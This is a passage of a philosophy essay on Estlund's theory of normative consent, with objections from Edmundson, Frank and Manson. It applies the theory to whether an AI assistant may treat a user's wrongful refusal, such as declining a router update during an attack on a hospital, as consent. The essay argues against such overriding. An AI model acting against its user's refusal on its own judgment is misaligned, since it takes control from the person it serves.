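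That last step would suit a developer, since it removes the need to ask, but the theory has met strong objections. *Consent & Its Cousins* (Edmundson, 2011) argues that theories like Estlund's have too few of the virtues of real consent to justify a duty to obey the state. *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* (Estlund, 2011) quotes one of Edmundson's cases. A destitute man asks a passing wealthy man for the $5 bill in his hand, to buy food he desperately needs. The wealthy man refuses, which is very wrong. If the need were dire enough, the destitute man might be justified in taking the money by force. But Edmundson argues that if wrongful refusals can be void, the destitute man should also be entitled to regard the money as a gift, which it clearly wasn't. Gopal Sreenivasan raised a similar objection.

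Estlund replies that "normative consent permits nothing". It can put Joe under a duty to follow instructions, but it never permits one person to do something to another, so it doesn't turn the $5 into a gift. Estlund had already set similar limits in 2005. If someone wrongly refuses to be touched, touching him is still forbidden. If you have lent a friend your car several times and he won't lend you his for a trip to the cinema, he treats you badly, but you still may not take his car.

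Estlund allows one exception outside questions of authority. If a man never lets his flatmate play her stereo, Estlund thinks she may play it anyway after enough refusals. Edmundson would say the man has forfeited his right to object, which Estlund regards as the same point. The stereo is hers, and playing it doesn't interfere with the man's body or property, whereas borrowing a car interferes with its owner's property. Estlund suspects this difference matters but admits he has no criterion for deciding which wrongful refusals are void.

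In *Against Normative Consent*, Frank argues that the theory faces a dilemma. If a duty is exact, imagining consent adds nothing to it. Everyone already has a duty not to kill other people for pleasure, for example, so a further duty to consent to that arrangement would be superfluous. If a duty leaves a choice, nobody can say which consent to imagine. A man who has agreed to lend his neighbours one garden tool a month has to lend something, but he can choose which tool. Frank says that Joe either already has a duty to obey the flight attendant or has only a duty not to get in her way, which he can fulfil without promising her anything.

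The same dilemma arises for an assistant. Suppose criminals are using a man's faulty router to attack a hospital, and he stubbornly refuses to let his assistant install the update that would stop them. His refusal is surely wrong. If he has a duty to install that particular update, the danger to the hospital explains why, and pretending that he consented adds nothing to the explanation. But perhaps his duty is only to stop his router from harming people. He could do that by unplugging it or buying another, so the assistant has no basis for treating him as having consented to the update.

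The philosopher Saunders applied Estlund's idea to organ donation. He argued that most people have a duty to donate, so doctors could use the organs of people who had neither agreed nor refused, but would have to respect an explicit refusal even if it was made for bad reasons. Manson replies in *Normative Consent Is Not Consent* that consent has almost no role in this scheme, because doctors may act unless somebody refuses. The scheme also goes beyond the limit Estlund later stated, because it would permit surgeons to do something to a person's body.

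Estlund's theory covers only refusals that are morally wrong, and most mistaken refusals aren't, so it doesn't let an assistant override a refusal just because the assistant judges it mistaken. A man who turns down a cheaper electricity contract because he likes his present supplier may lose money, but he wrongs nobody. Even a wrongful refusal would at most leave him with a duty to follow certain instructions. It wouldn't let the assistant use his card or sign his name. The refusal must also actually be wrong, not just wrong in the assistant's opinion.

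Other people can still protect themselves from a wrongful refusal. To stop the attack on the hospital, the man's internet provider could disconnect his router and justify this by the danger, without claiming that he had agreed. If his assistant could instead treat his refusals as void whenever it judged them wrong, he would never know which ones it would respect. Anyone could reasonably reject that rule, because people need their refusals respected mainly when others think those refusals are mistaken.
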